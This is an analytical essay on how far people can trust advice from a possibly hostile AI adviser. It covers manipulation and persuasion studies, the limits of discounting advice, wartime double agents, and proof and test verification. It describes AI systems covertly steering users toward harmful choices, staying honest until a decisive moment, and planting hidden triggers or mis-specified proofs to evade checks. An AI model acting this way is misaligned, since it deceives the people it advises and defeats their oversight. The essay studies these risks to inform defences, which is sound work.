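In the coin-jar experiment, half of the estimators with a self-interested adviser knew about the conflict of interest. Most people who consult an AI have no such warning. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) studied how people respond without one. The 233 participants faced hypothetical decisions about money, such as which product to buy, or about personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, which participants rated before and after talking to an AI assistant.

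The researchers told one version of the assistant to help the user, and another to steer the user covertly towards a harmful option. They gave a third the same hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics. They did not ask participants whether they suspected a hidden motive, but some mentioned this suspicion in their feedback.

| | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
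|---|---|---|---|
| Money: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% or 35.8% | 61.4% or 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Money: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Money: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Personal: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Personal: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

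The first row gives two sets of figures because the paper's summary and its results section disagree. In both sets, giving the assistant a hidden aim raised the share of participants who moved to a harmful financial option by at least 26 percentage points. Most participants also found the assistants with hidden aims helpful. In the financial decisions, 86.8% found the assistant with a hidden aim but no tactics helpful, compared with 97.5% for the honest one.

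The psychological tactics did not increase the share of participants who chose badly. They did make the assistant's steering easier to notice in the money decisions, though more than two thirds of those participants still didn't mention it. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause this kind of harm. A developer therefore can't rule it out by checking that nobody taught the model to manipulate.

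The experiment was small, with about 40 people in each of its six groups, and nobody lost money by choosing badly. Participants had no reason to think the assistant might be working against them. In the report's terms, they were acting as if α were close to 1, so the experiment measured the harm from misplaced trust but not how well people would discount an adviser they doubted.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine larger studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or read information cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they reported their views and decided whether to act on them, including with money. In one version the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, and in another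 they gave it a covert goal but told it not to deceive.

Akbulut and colleagues found that the model could change both beliefs and behaviour, and that its effects differed markedly by subject and country. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. A principal who found few signs of manipulation in an oracle's answers would therefore have learned little about how much the answers had influenced them.

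### How much more persuasive an AI is

A superhuman oracle may also argue better than any human adviser. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measures how persuasive current models already are. Researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, each person rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether the partner was a human or an AI. The table compares the persuasive effects of each group of human persuaders and the AI models, relative to a chat about something unrelated.

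| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

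AI also outperformed human persuaders at changing behaviour. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and an AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage came from how much it could say. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

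Listeners could rarely tell honest partners from dishonest ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether the listener thought the partner had lied. So a person who feels informed and convinced after consulting an AI has learned almost nothing about whether it was honest, because a dishonest AI could have produced the same feeling.

The AI's lead over the best humans was four or five points on a 100-point scale, so these results don't show that an AI can persuade anyone of anything. The lead was also smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0). The stakes were low, and people may listen differently when a war or a merger depends on the answer. But these were 2025 and 2026 models, and a superhuman adviser would presumably be more persuasive.

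Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the same people had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. But a principal who decides on the day the advice arrives would feel the full effect.

### Taking back an influence one knows about

Knowing how much to discount an adviser's advice helps only if people can apply the discount after hearing the adviser's case. Cain's thesis reviews evidence that they often can't. In one mock trial, the judge told jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence, but the median award was $15 million when the plaintiff asked for $15 million to $50 million, and $50 million when the plaintiff asked for $50 million to $150 million.

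To test warnings, Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, and suggested an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to get an artificially high answer, and others that it came from someone trying to get a low one. A third group learned that it was random, and the rest saw a vague warning of the kind that companies print. The students' answers followed the suggestions, and the type of warning made no significant difference. This tests discounting more closely than the coin jars did, because students in the first two groups knew which way to correct and still didn't do it. Cain had not written the experiment up separately. Every student also received some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show what they would have done without one.

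People may also follow advice that they have stopped trusting. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the adviser less but felt more pressure to comply, because refusing would have looked like an accusation. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, calls this the burden of disclosure. A minister who doesn't worry about offending an AI may still worry about offending the colleagues who recommended it.

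Suppose the triage doctor knows the right trust region but, like the coin-jar estimators, corrects her estimate only about halfway to it. At α = 0.9, she should treat a report of 0.98 as 0.76, but she treats it as 0.87. A hostile AI could exploit this by always reporting certainty, which would lower her guarantee from 56% of the AI's value to 47%. At α = 0.75, her guarantee would fall from 20% to −11%.

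At the lower figure, she loses even if she aims for a larger discount. If she tries to ignore every report completely but gets only halfway, she breaks even at α = 0.75 and loses below it. A doctor who can correct only halfway should therefore leave the message unopened unless she trusts the AI considerably more than a doctor with perfect self-control would need to.

### Remedies

Deciding on an answer before reading the advice doesn't make people immune to it. In the weight-of-advice experiments, people wrote down their own estimate first and still moved 32% of the way towards advice from advisers described as poor.

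However, a principal who writes down an estimate beforehand can discount the advice by arithmetic. Suppose a ministry expects a rival to build 40 ships and gives the oracle a weight of 30%. If the oracle forecasts 100, the ministry plans for 58, however persuasive the oracle's argument is. Someone who has not read the argument can do the sum. For the triage doctor at α = 0.9, the best fixed weight is about 63%, which guarantees her 47% of the AI's value. Clipping guarantees more, so it's better to write down the trust region itself if she can.

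Dworczak and Smolin recommend fixing such a rule in advance, but none of the experiments in this section tested it with real people, who might override it when the oracle's case seemed strong enough. A fixed weight also doesn't help when the oracle proposes a plan instead of a number, because there may be no sensible way to carry out 30% of a plan.

Some other remedies have direct evidence behind them:

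- **A better explanation of the warning.** People may take a disclosure as a sign that the adviser is open and trustworthy. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted the advice more when they knew that the law required the disclosure.
- **An unbiased second adviser.** Robertson (2011) found that having one was the strongest influence on how well laypeople did. He also found them poor judges of when they needed one, and suggested making second opinions compulsory or subsidising them.
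- **Short answers.** Hackenburg and colleagues' limits on length and speed removed about 30% of the AI's effect on attitudes. The limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and an honest adviser would also have less room to explain itself.

Privacy might reduce the pressure people feel to follow advice after an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, since Cain and Banker report that people comply less when they can refuse unobserved or find another excuse to refuse.

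Waiting before acting on an AI's advice might help too, because persuasion fades, but no one has tested a delay as a defence. The influence of an honest AI's advice might fade just as quickly, and by then the decision could be overdue.

Researchers are also building tools that flag manipulation during a conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that shows users when an AI may be steering them, and evaluates it by how far their beliefs shift. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant sees 28 messages from an assistant, 10 of which are scripted manipulations. The experiment separately measures whether people recognise a suspicious message and whether it changes their decision. The distinction matters because, in Sabour and colleagues' study of money decisions, an assistant that used psychological tactics drew more than twice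 as many remarks about hidden motives as one that didn't, yet led just as many people to a harmful choice.

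## Wartime spies suspected of being double agents

The people in those experiments risked a few pounds at most. During the Second World War, governments had to decide whether to act on information from spies who might have been under enemy control. In three cases we can compare what the receiving government believed with what was true. The Soviet government doubted genuine agents in Britain, the German government doubted a genuine spy in Turkey, and German intelligence trusted an agent who was working for Britain. In each case, α is the receiver's probability that the source was on its side. Nobody recorded these probabilities, so the values below are rough estimates based on what officials said and did.

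### Moscow and the Cambridge Five

Kim Philby, Donald Maclean, Guy Burgess, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross became Soviet agents after studying at Cambridge in the 1930s. By the middle of the war they had between them worked in the Foreign Office, the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), which spied abroad, the security service MI5, and the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park. All five were really working for Moscow. Dunton's *Confessions from the Cambridge Five* introduces the MI5 files on Philby, Blunt and Cairncross, which include transcripts of their interrogations. Moscow could not know at the time that the five were genuine, and between 1942 and 1944 many officers at its intelligence headquarters concluded that the British were controlling all of them.

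Moscow suspected the agents partly because they seemed too good to be true. According to a New York Review of Books essay on three books about the spies, headquarters could not believe that British intelligence would give sensitive work to men with known communist pasts. Philby said he had got into secret work through a chance meeting with a fellow journalist, and had then found Burgess in the same organisation. When he reported that his new employers had asked him to set up a school for saboteurs, Moscow did not believe that the British lacked one. Stalin also assumed that a foreigner who had betrayed his own country would deceive him next.

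The other reason was that the spies' reports seemed incomplete. Moscow asked Philby for a list of British spies in Russia, and he replied that there were none. *Triplex* (West and Tsarev, 2009) prints translated documents from the Soviet archives that show why this answer raised suspicion. One Soviet memorandum contains a complaint that neither Blunt nor any other source had sent serious material on MI5's operations against Soviet establishments. In April 1943 Elena Modrzhinskaya, the analyst who later accused the Five, wrote a long report on British espionage against the Soviet Union. She believed that British informants there included a professor, a prominent doctor and people close to leading party and military circles, and she was sure that the messages in her files were only a fraction of what British agents were sending home.

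Her reasoning was sound if her premise was right. Suppose Moscow starts with α at 0.8 and thinks there is only a 10% chance that Britain has no spies in Russia. An honest agent with full access would say "none" one time in ten, while a British plant would always say it. By Bayes's rule, α falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.2), or about 0.29. If Moscow had put the chance of no spies at 50%, α would have fallen only to 0.67. Philby lost trust because his answer was surprising, and he would have lost the same amount whether or not it was true.

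The premise had some basis. Modrzhinskaya's report quotes messages between SIS in London and its officers in Russia, who got much of their information from Polish officials and soldiers. But West and Tsarev say that Soviet analysts based the reports in their book largely on material from the Five. So some of Modrzhinskaya's evidence that Britain was spying on Russia probably came from the Five, whom she suspected of hiding that spying.

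Moscow also knew that the British were skilled at this kind of deception, and that one of the Five took part in it. A Soviet paper of May 1944 describes British plans for misleading Germany and reproduces two of them in full. One of these plans lists Major Blunt among the officers who were to consider how to spread false stories through channels in London. Another Soviet paper describes how MI5 caught German agents and made them send false reports home.

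### What Moscow did with its doubts

Soviet headquarters repeatedly made Philby write out his life story so that analysts could look for contradictions, even while he was working long hours for them. Soviet officers in London spent hours defending their agents, and headquarters blamed them for it. Moscow also sent a team to London to follow the Five and catch them meeting their British controllers, though they had none. An SIS officer told one of Philby's biographers that a second analyst had recommended assassinating all five, but this is hearsay.

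Moscow stayed in contact and kept the material. In 1943 Cairncross supplied details of the Tiger tank's armour and of German plans for the battle of Kursk, and The New York Review of Books credits him with enabling the Soviet victory there. Other historians give more weight to the Red Army's own reconnaissance and to other agents. Moscow could safely believe him about German tanks without deciding whether he was a plant. Britain wanted the Soviet Union to beat Germany, so even an agent under British control would probably have told the truth about the tanks. Britain had more reason to lie about its own espionage and its postwar intentions.

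Moscow should therefore have discounted reports about Germany lightly and reports about Britain heavily, and it roughly did. The reports it is known to have rejected were mostly about the British services. Because it rejected them, it kept looking for spy networks that did not exist.

The officers who met the Five seem to have been confident in them, with α perhaps at 0.9, while Modrzhinskaya's view implies an α near 0.1. For headquarters as a whole, a fair guess is that α fell to 0.2 or 0.3 at its lowest. The people deciding also had personal reasons to be suspicious. Stalin's police had shot two of Philby's early controllers, so an officer could lose his life by vouching for a plant but risked little by doubting a genuine agent. Headquarters promoted Modrzhinskaya to colonel even after it cleared the Five. Under the simplest rule, an officer who could lose his life by trusting a plant would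 want α close to 1 before trusting anyone.

Given what Moscow knew in 1942, it was reasonable to have some suspicion that the Five were plants but not to be nearly certain of it, because giving away some of what reached Moscow would have seriously harmed Britain. Modrzhinskaya's report identifies SIS officers and their codes. It also reveals that the British had recruited a Soviet colonel, Nikolaev, in Istanbul in early 1942. If one of the Five supplied the information about Nikolaev, British controllers would have had to sacrifice a source inside Soviet military intelligence to make a plant more credible. The sacrifice might have been small, however, since another message shows that Nikolaev was under suspicion by June 1942.

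Philby's own assurances were much weaker evidence. *Finding Treasure Troves*, a study of Norwegian and Russian intelligence archives, quotes one of his early reports from SIS, in which he warned that the document would certainly be traced to him if anyone found it, but a plant could have written the same warning without risking anything.

Independent confirmation restored trust. In June 1944 Moscow told its London officers that other sources had largely corroborated important SIS documents from Philby, and that it would have to reconsider the whole group. This was better evidence than rereading his autobiography, because the other sources did not depend on him.

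The order of events is uncertain. The New York Review of Books places Philby's answer of "none" after his appointment as head of the SIS section working against the Soviet Union. Coldspur, a blog on intelligence history, dates that appointment to October 1944, months after the corroboration. Either Moscow asked the question earlier, which seems likely, or it still had doubts after clearing him. Much of the story also comes from retired Soviet officers who were selling their memories. The spies' confessions are not much more reliable. In 1964 Blunt talked to MI5 in return for immunity, and West and Tsarev report that MI5 later concluded he had been protecting some suspects and steering investigators towards people already under investigation.

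### Berlin and the ambassador's valet

Elyesa Bazna was valet to the British ambassador in Ankara, the capital of neutral Turkey. From October 1943 he photographed the ambassador's secret papers and sold the films to the German embassy, which gave him the code name Cicero. The papers included accounts of the Allied leaders' conferences at Cairo and Tehran.

Cicero was an obvious candidate for a trap, since he was a servant offering the Germans an enemy ambassador's secrets for a large sum. He told them that he hated the British, which they had no way to test. The British were also trying to plant papers at the time. According to the Soviet paper on British deception, the London office that ran it in January drew up a false plan for 1944, intending to pass it to the Germans as authentic. Berlin's suspicion of Cicero was mistaken, but it was right that the British might plant a document.

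Heatts, in *Footnote to Cicero*, a declassified CIA article, writes that the Germans delayed acting because they suspected Cicero's motives, and that a secretary at their embassy exposed him before they were convinced. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing the memoir by L. C. Moyzisch, who bought the films for the Germans, blames wrangling in Berlin for the waste of Cicero's intelligence. The foreign ministry and the security service were rivals, and each had reasons to doubt a source that the other might get credit for. Rasor, describing a 1999 history of the affair in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, notes that German intelligence did not believe the details about the invasion of Normandy.

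Heatts goes further and says the Germans never used the information. This is a little too strong, because the German ambassador, Franz von Papen, drew on it when he pressed Turkey to stay out of the war. But there is no sign that the information changed any German military plan.

Sources also disagree about how much the papers could have changed. Kirkus Reviews says they gave details of Operation Overlord, the invasion of France, months in advance. Most later accounts say they revealed little more than the code name, and neither the place nor the date. In November 1943 Hitler had already ordered the army to strengthen its defences in the west, so a warning that the Allies would attack there in 1944 would not have changed his mind.

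A paper on the use of Turkish air bases might have mattered more. It said the bases were meant to keep up a threat in the eastern Mediterranean until Overlord began, which implied that Germany could safely move troops out of the Balkans. But Britain was trying to convince Germany that the main Allied effort in the spring of 1944 would be in the Balkans. Germany had access to the genuine paper but could not tell whether to trust it or the false British story.

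A reasonable α for Berlin in late 1943 would be about 0.5. Suppose that moving several divisions out of the Balkans would have gained Germany 10 if Cicero was genuine and lost it 30 if he was a trap. The threshold for moving them is then 0.75, which is above α, so Germany was right not to act on his word alone. But it could have checked for a trap. If the British had planted the paper to lure troops away, they must have been preparing to attack the Balkans, and German reconnaissance could have looked for the ships. Berlin could also have moved one division and waited.

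Berlin had little to lose by buying and testing the films, because much of the money it paid was forged. It was reasonable to be suspicious at first, but Berlin should not have left the question unresolved for several months. Heatts points out that if Germany had been using the papers, Britain would have had reason to suspect a leak. American officials, tipped off by the secretary, did tell the British that a spy called Cicero was passing something important to the Germans, but so far as Heatts knows, the British took no action.

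Some writers have argued that Berlin was right to be suspicious. After the war, the former head of SIS reportedly claimed that Cicero had been under British control. Most historians reject this, partly because the papers were genuine and losing them was embarrassing. If Cicero was under British control, Britain took a considerable risk by giving Germany real secrets, which Germany hardly used.

### The agent Germany trusted

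Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who hated Nazism, offered to spy for Britain in 1941. The British turned him away, so he got German intelligence to recruit him, hoping this would make him more useful to the British. The Germans believed he had gone to England, but he was in Lisbon, inventing reports with the help of a guidebook. MI5 brought him to London in April 1942 and gave him the code name Garbo. With his case officer, Tomás Harris, he invented 27 sub-agents and wrote to the Germans in their names.

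MI5 built up Garbo's standing with the Germans by having him send true reports that were either harmless or late. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, he wrote that a convoy had left Scotland painted in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked before the landings but arrived after them. The Germans regretted the delay and called his reports magnificent.

The same method worked on the morning of the Normandy landings, 6 June 1944. MI5 let Garbo radio a warning a few hours before the first troops came ashore, too late for Germany to gain much from it. The German operator in Madrid wasn't listening until later that morning, so MI5 could add more true details that no longer mattered. Garbo complained bitterly about his German handlers' negligence.

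Three days later, Garbo used the trust he had built to send a false report that Normandy was a diversion, meant to draw German reserves away before a larger attack in the Pas-de-Calais, the part of France nearest to England. The army that was to make the attack did not exist. His message reached Hitler's headquarters, which reversed an order sending reserves, including an armoured division, from that area towards Normandy. Germany kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas-de-Calais through July and into August. In late July, the Germans told Garbo that he had won the Iron Cross.

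Garbo's case is close to Sobel's model of an enemy who tells the truth until the decision that matters most. The Germans seem to have had an α of 0.95 or more for Garbo, since their high command's intelligence summaries used 62 of his reports. His record did not justify that figure. A controlled agent can send accurate information late as easily as an honest one, so accurate reports that arrived late should barely have raised α. Reports that were true, important and early enough to hurt Britain would have been good evidence that he was honest, but he supplied almost none.

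The Germans checked him against their other agents in Britain, who largely agreed with him. But MI5 controlled those agents too, so their agreement was no evidence that he was loyal. The British also read German coded messages, so they could see which lies the Germans believed and adjust the next ones, while the Germans had no comparable view of MI5.

There were warning signs that Garbo was a double agent. His message of 9 June took about two hours to send by radio, long enough for British direction-finders to locate a real spy. The police in wartime Britain had also apparently not caught him in over two years.

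### How much difference Garbo made

Historians disagree about whether Garbo's lie changed what Germany did. In the traditional view, it kept the reserves away from Normandy for weeks when they might have driven the Allies back into the sea. Some historians think this exaggerates his importance, because German commanders already expected an attack in the Pas-de-Calais and would have kept troops there anyway. The commanders had also overestimated how many divisions the Allies had in England.

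To see what the dispute depends on, suppose an honest Garbo would have reported the truth about a second landing and a controlled one the opposite. The table gives the probability Germany should have assigned to a second landing after his message, for different values of α and of Germany's prior belief.

| α for Garbo | Second landing thought 30% likely beforehand | 50% likely | 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
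| 0.95 | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 75% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 50% | 70% |

If the Germans already thought a second landing 70% likely, they had good reason to keep their divisions in place even if they gave Garbo at most an even chance of being genuine. If they thought it only 30% likely, his message could have been decisive, but only because they trusted him so much. In the middle column, the answer is α. The worst-case rule moderates an extreme report from a fully informed adviser in the same way.

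The effect of Garbo's message is also hard to isolate because fake radio traffic and dummy equipment supported the same story. The Germans were checking Garbo against evidence that the British had also arranged. The British plans in the Soviet paper show how much staging officials were considering for an earlier set of lies. They discussed raising the price of Norwegian government bonds to suggest a coming attack on Norway, planting an awkward question in Parliament about a shortage of landing craft, and chartering neutral ships for the summer.

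Their decision to keep some troops in the Pas-de-Calais in early June was therefore defensible, but they were too confident in Garbo. With α at 0.75, they would still have feared a second landing at first, but they would have had more reason to change their minds as the weeks passed without one. Of the three receivers, Germany probably made the most damaging mistake, even though it had more than two years of Garbo's reports to judge him by.

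### How a spy differs from an oracle

All three sources mainly supplied information, and the people who received it knew how to use it. Soviet engineers, for example, could work out for themselves what kind of shell would pierce a Tiger tank. A superhuman adviser might instead propose a campaign, and even a principal who knew that every fact in it was accurate could not be sure the plan was good.

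The receivers could also check their sources. Moscow compared Philby's documents with papers from elsewhere and had people followed through London. Berlin could compare the ambassador's papers with what the Allies did next. These checks worked only if the enemy did not also control the evidence, as Garbo's case shows. Such checks may not be available with an oracle, because the principal may have few other sources that know enough to contradict it.

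None of the spies was much cleverer than the officers who judged them. Keeping Garbo's story consistent took Harris, MI5's other controlled agents and a large military staff, and they still made mistakes that the Germans could have noticed, though a more capable liar would make fewer. The Cambridge case suggests that a receiver may also misjudge an honest source who knows more than it does. Philby correctly reported that there were no spies, and Moscow took this as proof that he was hiding them.

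These cases are also a biased sample, because historians know about them only because the truth came out through confessions, defectors or opened archives. An agent who deceived his handlers and left no trace would not appear in any comparison. The famous cases therefore can't show how often states trusted sources they should have doubted, and they are even weaker evidence of how often an AI adviser would deserve trust.

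## How much strategic advice survives distrust

Moscow could use Cairncross's figures on the Tiger tank without knowing whether he was loyal, because Soviet engineers could test shells against armour of that thickness. Similarly, a principal who distrusts an oracle can still use its advice if they can check it. But the most valuable advice may be impossible to check. In that case the principal could safely use only the oracle's minor answers and would lose most of its strategic value.

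### Whether people can check anything that matters

The best-known argument for this view is in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism about AI that MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky published in June 2022. The argument concerns pivotal acts, which are actions large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the graphics chips that AI runs on.

Yudkowsky concludes that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world and safe to use once people have checked it. An AI that could plan such an act would have to know something people don't, or they could carry it out already. People would need that same knowledge to foresee everything the plan would do. The plan would also unfold in a world that nobody fully understands, and the AI could mislead people by choosing what to show them. Yudkowsky argues that if people could follow all the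 effects of an AI's plan beforehand, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. He also doubts that a second AI could do the checking, because two sufficiently intelligent systems could agree that the one that made the plan will share its gains with the one that checks it.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He calls the claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every field of research "verification is much, much easier than generation". He also argues that no single act has to be pivotal, since aligned AI could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as alignment research or convincing demonstrations of the risk. He expects AI to become useful for this work before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Jan Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*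 gives an everyday example of easy verification. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a program, but they can easily confirm a bug if a model points to the line and an input that breaks it.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a researcher traces their disagreement with Christiano mainly to how easy checking is. If the researcher changed that one belief, their other views on AI would mostly match Christiano's.

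The two sides partly mean different things by checking. Engineers check a design by building a prototype and trying it. Yudkowsky means checking an act before anyone carries it out, and such an act can't be tried without carrying it out. Christiano's experience is also mostly of research by people who were not planting flaws. Even an accidental flaw can be hard to find. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake.

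A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* defends a weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim. People might in principle be able to understand a design for machines that destroy chips, but they could need months or years to be sure that the machines would attack only chips, and not people or the AI's off-switch. On this view, the obstacle is the time needed to check the advice, which depends on the kind of advice.

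### What a check is worth

The simplest rule needs only one change to allow for checking. Let c be the share of hostile advice that the check catches. If the check is free and never rejects honest advice, the adviser is worth

αG − (1 − α)(1 − c)L,

or zero if that is negative. The table uses the earlier figures for a plan with a hidden trap, which gains 90 if the adviser is aligned and loses 900 if it is hostile.

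| α | Check catches everything | Catches 90% | Catches half | Catches nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 72 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 72 | 36 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 86 | 81 | 63 | 41 |
| 0.99 | 89 | 88 | 85 | 80 |

At α = 0.9, distrust removes all the value of unchecked advice, but only a fifth of the value if a check catches 90% of hostile advice. Without a check, distrust removes more than half the value unless α is above about 0.95. Whether distrust destroys most of an oracle's value therefore depends on c, the share of hostile advice that the check catches.

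### Proofs that a computer checks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggests asking an untrusted oracle questions that are hard to answer but easy to check, with mathematical proofs as the model case. OpenAI provided a large example on 6 October 2026 by publishing 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model produced them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

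A proof that passes such a check is valid whoever wrote it, so α hardly matters. A hostile oracle can refuse to help, but it cannot get a false step past the computer. Without a machine check, the reader has to trust the source or check the proof themselves. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. Infobae reports that he is worried about the proofs without Lean code, which make up more than half of the total.

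Checking can be much quicker than inventing, as Christiano claims. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Its model took about 88 hours to find the proof, and formalizing and verifying it in Lean took another 17.

But a computer checks only the statement that somebody wrote in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, compared OpenAI's Lean code with its written proof and found that the two don't match. The code often assumes stronger bounds than the corresponding results in the written proof, so it can't guarantee that the written proof is correct. The damage is probably limited. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the written proof, and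 OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

A hostile oracle could use such a gap deliberately. A water authority might ask for a proof that its software can never open both gates of a dam at once, and the oracle might prove only that no single command can do it, although two commands in a row can. The proof would pass the check, and the authority would be protected only if someone read the exact statement and noticed the omission. Reading the statement and its definitions is far less work than reading the proof, because they are usually much shorter. Some gaps are easy to find automatically. Lean marks any step left unproved with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reported that the code for ten results OpenAI released in August did not contain the word. OpenAI's staff had helped to formalise those proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten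 advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

A correct proof can still be harmful to publish. An oracle could prove that a fast method breaks the encryption used by the principal's banks and never mention a repair that it also knows. To notice this kind of steering, the principal would have to know what else the oracle could have proved. OpenAI's release came from an evaluation that posed roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too. Some of the questions are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model chose them itself. Nobody has suggested that the selection was malicious, but the Lean code couldn't show whether it was.

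A machine-checkable proof also doesn't help people who can't see it. In late October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying much of physics, is mathematically sound. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so everyone else has to take the company's word for the result.

### Code and designs that people can test

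A navy can test-fire a new torpedo designed by an AI, and a bank can run new software on old transactions. Such tests catch some but not all hostile designs, and c is the fraction they catch. In the table's terms, a principal at α = 0.8 should use a tested design if c is above 60%. If c is 90%, the adviser is worth 54, compared with zero without testing.

The important measure of a check is the share it catches of the flaws a hostile designer would choose. A test suite that finds 99% of accidental bugs may find almost none of the deliberate ones. Suppose a hostile oracle writes control software for a drone that shuts down when it receives one particular 64-bit message. A million tests with random messages would have about one chance in 18 trillion of triggering the shutdown. Someone reading the code might notice the flaw, and an assistant of the kind Leike describes could point to the suspicious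 line. But reading is slower than testing, and a large program has many places to hide a flaw.

Tests also only cover what somebody thought to check. Writing down everything a program must and must not do can take as much work as writing the program. If nobody thinks to test a fuel additive for lung damage, it might pass every engine test and still harm people's lungs over twenty years.

A limited release tests the design and reduces the loss. If the navy equips 1% of its ships first and the design fails, it loses 9 ships instead of 900. A hostile designer would want the flaw to appear only after the whole fleet had the torpedo, so slow trials protect best against flaws that can't be delayed. At α = 0.5, a principal should be much choosier about designs whose effects take decades to appear than about designs whose faults appear within a week.

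### Forecasts that come due

The principal can score an oracle's forecasts once the outcomes are known, without understanding how the oracle reasons. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that someone who plans for the worst case can take forecasts at face value, even if they aren't fully calibrated, as long as, for each action, the forecasts that would lead to it are right on average. The paper calls this condition decision calibration.

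Suppose a port closes its flood barrier whenever the forecast chance of a flood is above 20%. Over 1,000 days, the oracle gives forecasts above 20% on 100 days, averaging 40%, and 40 of those days flood. On the other 900 days its forecasts average 2%, and 18 flood. Both averages match the flood rates, so the port should follow the forecasts. This holds even if floods came on 25% of the days given 30% and on 55% of the days given 50%. A shipping company that stays in harbour only when the chance is above 45% would need its own test, which the oracle would fail in that case. The paper shows that passing the tests for several decisions at once makes the forecasts safe to use in all of them.

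The result assumes that the averages will continue to hold, which is where α comes in. A hostile oracle could be perfectly calibrated until the storm that matters. It could also do great harm while staying calibrated. Calibration allows the 18 floods on days with low forecasts, and an oracle that knew exactly when each flood would come could make sure the most destructive flood was one of them. The port's test counts floods but ignores the damage each one does, so the port would have to score the oracle on damage as well.

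Many strategic forecasts, such as a prediction that a rival's economy will collapse by 2040, can't be scored in time to help someone deciding now. A government also faces few such questions from which to calculate an average score. Bostrom suggests checking a random sample of answers when checking every one is impractical. If an oracle answers 100 questions and ten answers are false, checking 20 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one answer is false, the chance is 20%. Bostrom adds that sampling can't show whether uncheckable answers are true, because a dishonest oracle may tell the truth only where it expects a check.

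### Plans that run only once

A plan for ending a war can't be tested with a prototype or averaged with other plans. The principal can check the facts in it, such as the strength of a bridge or the size of an army, but a hostile oracle would get those right. It would mislead through the conclusions it draws from the facts or through what it leaves out. With c near zero, the plan's value depends almost entirely on α, and at α = 0.9 the plan in the table is worth nothing.

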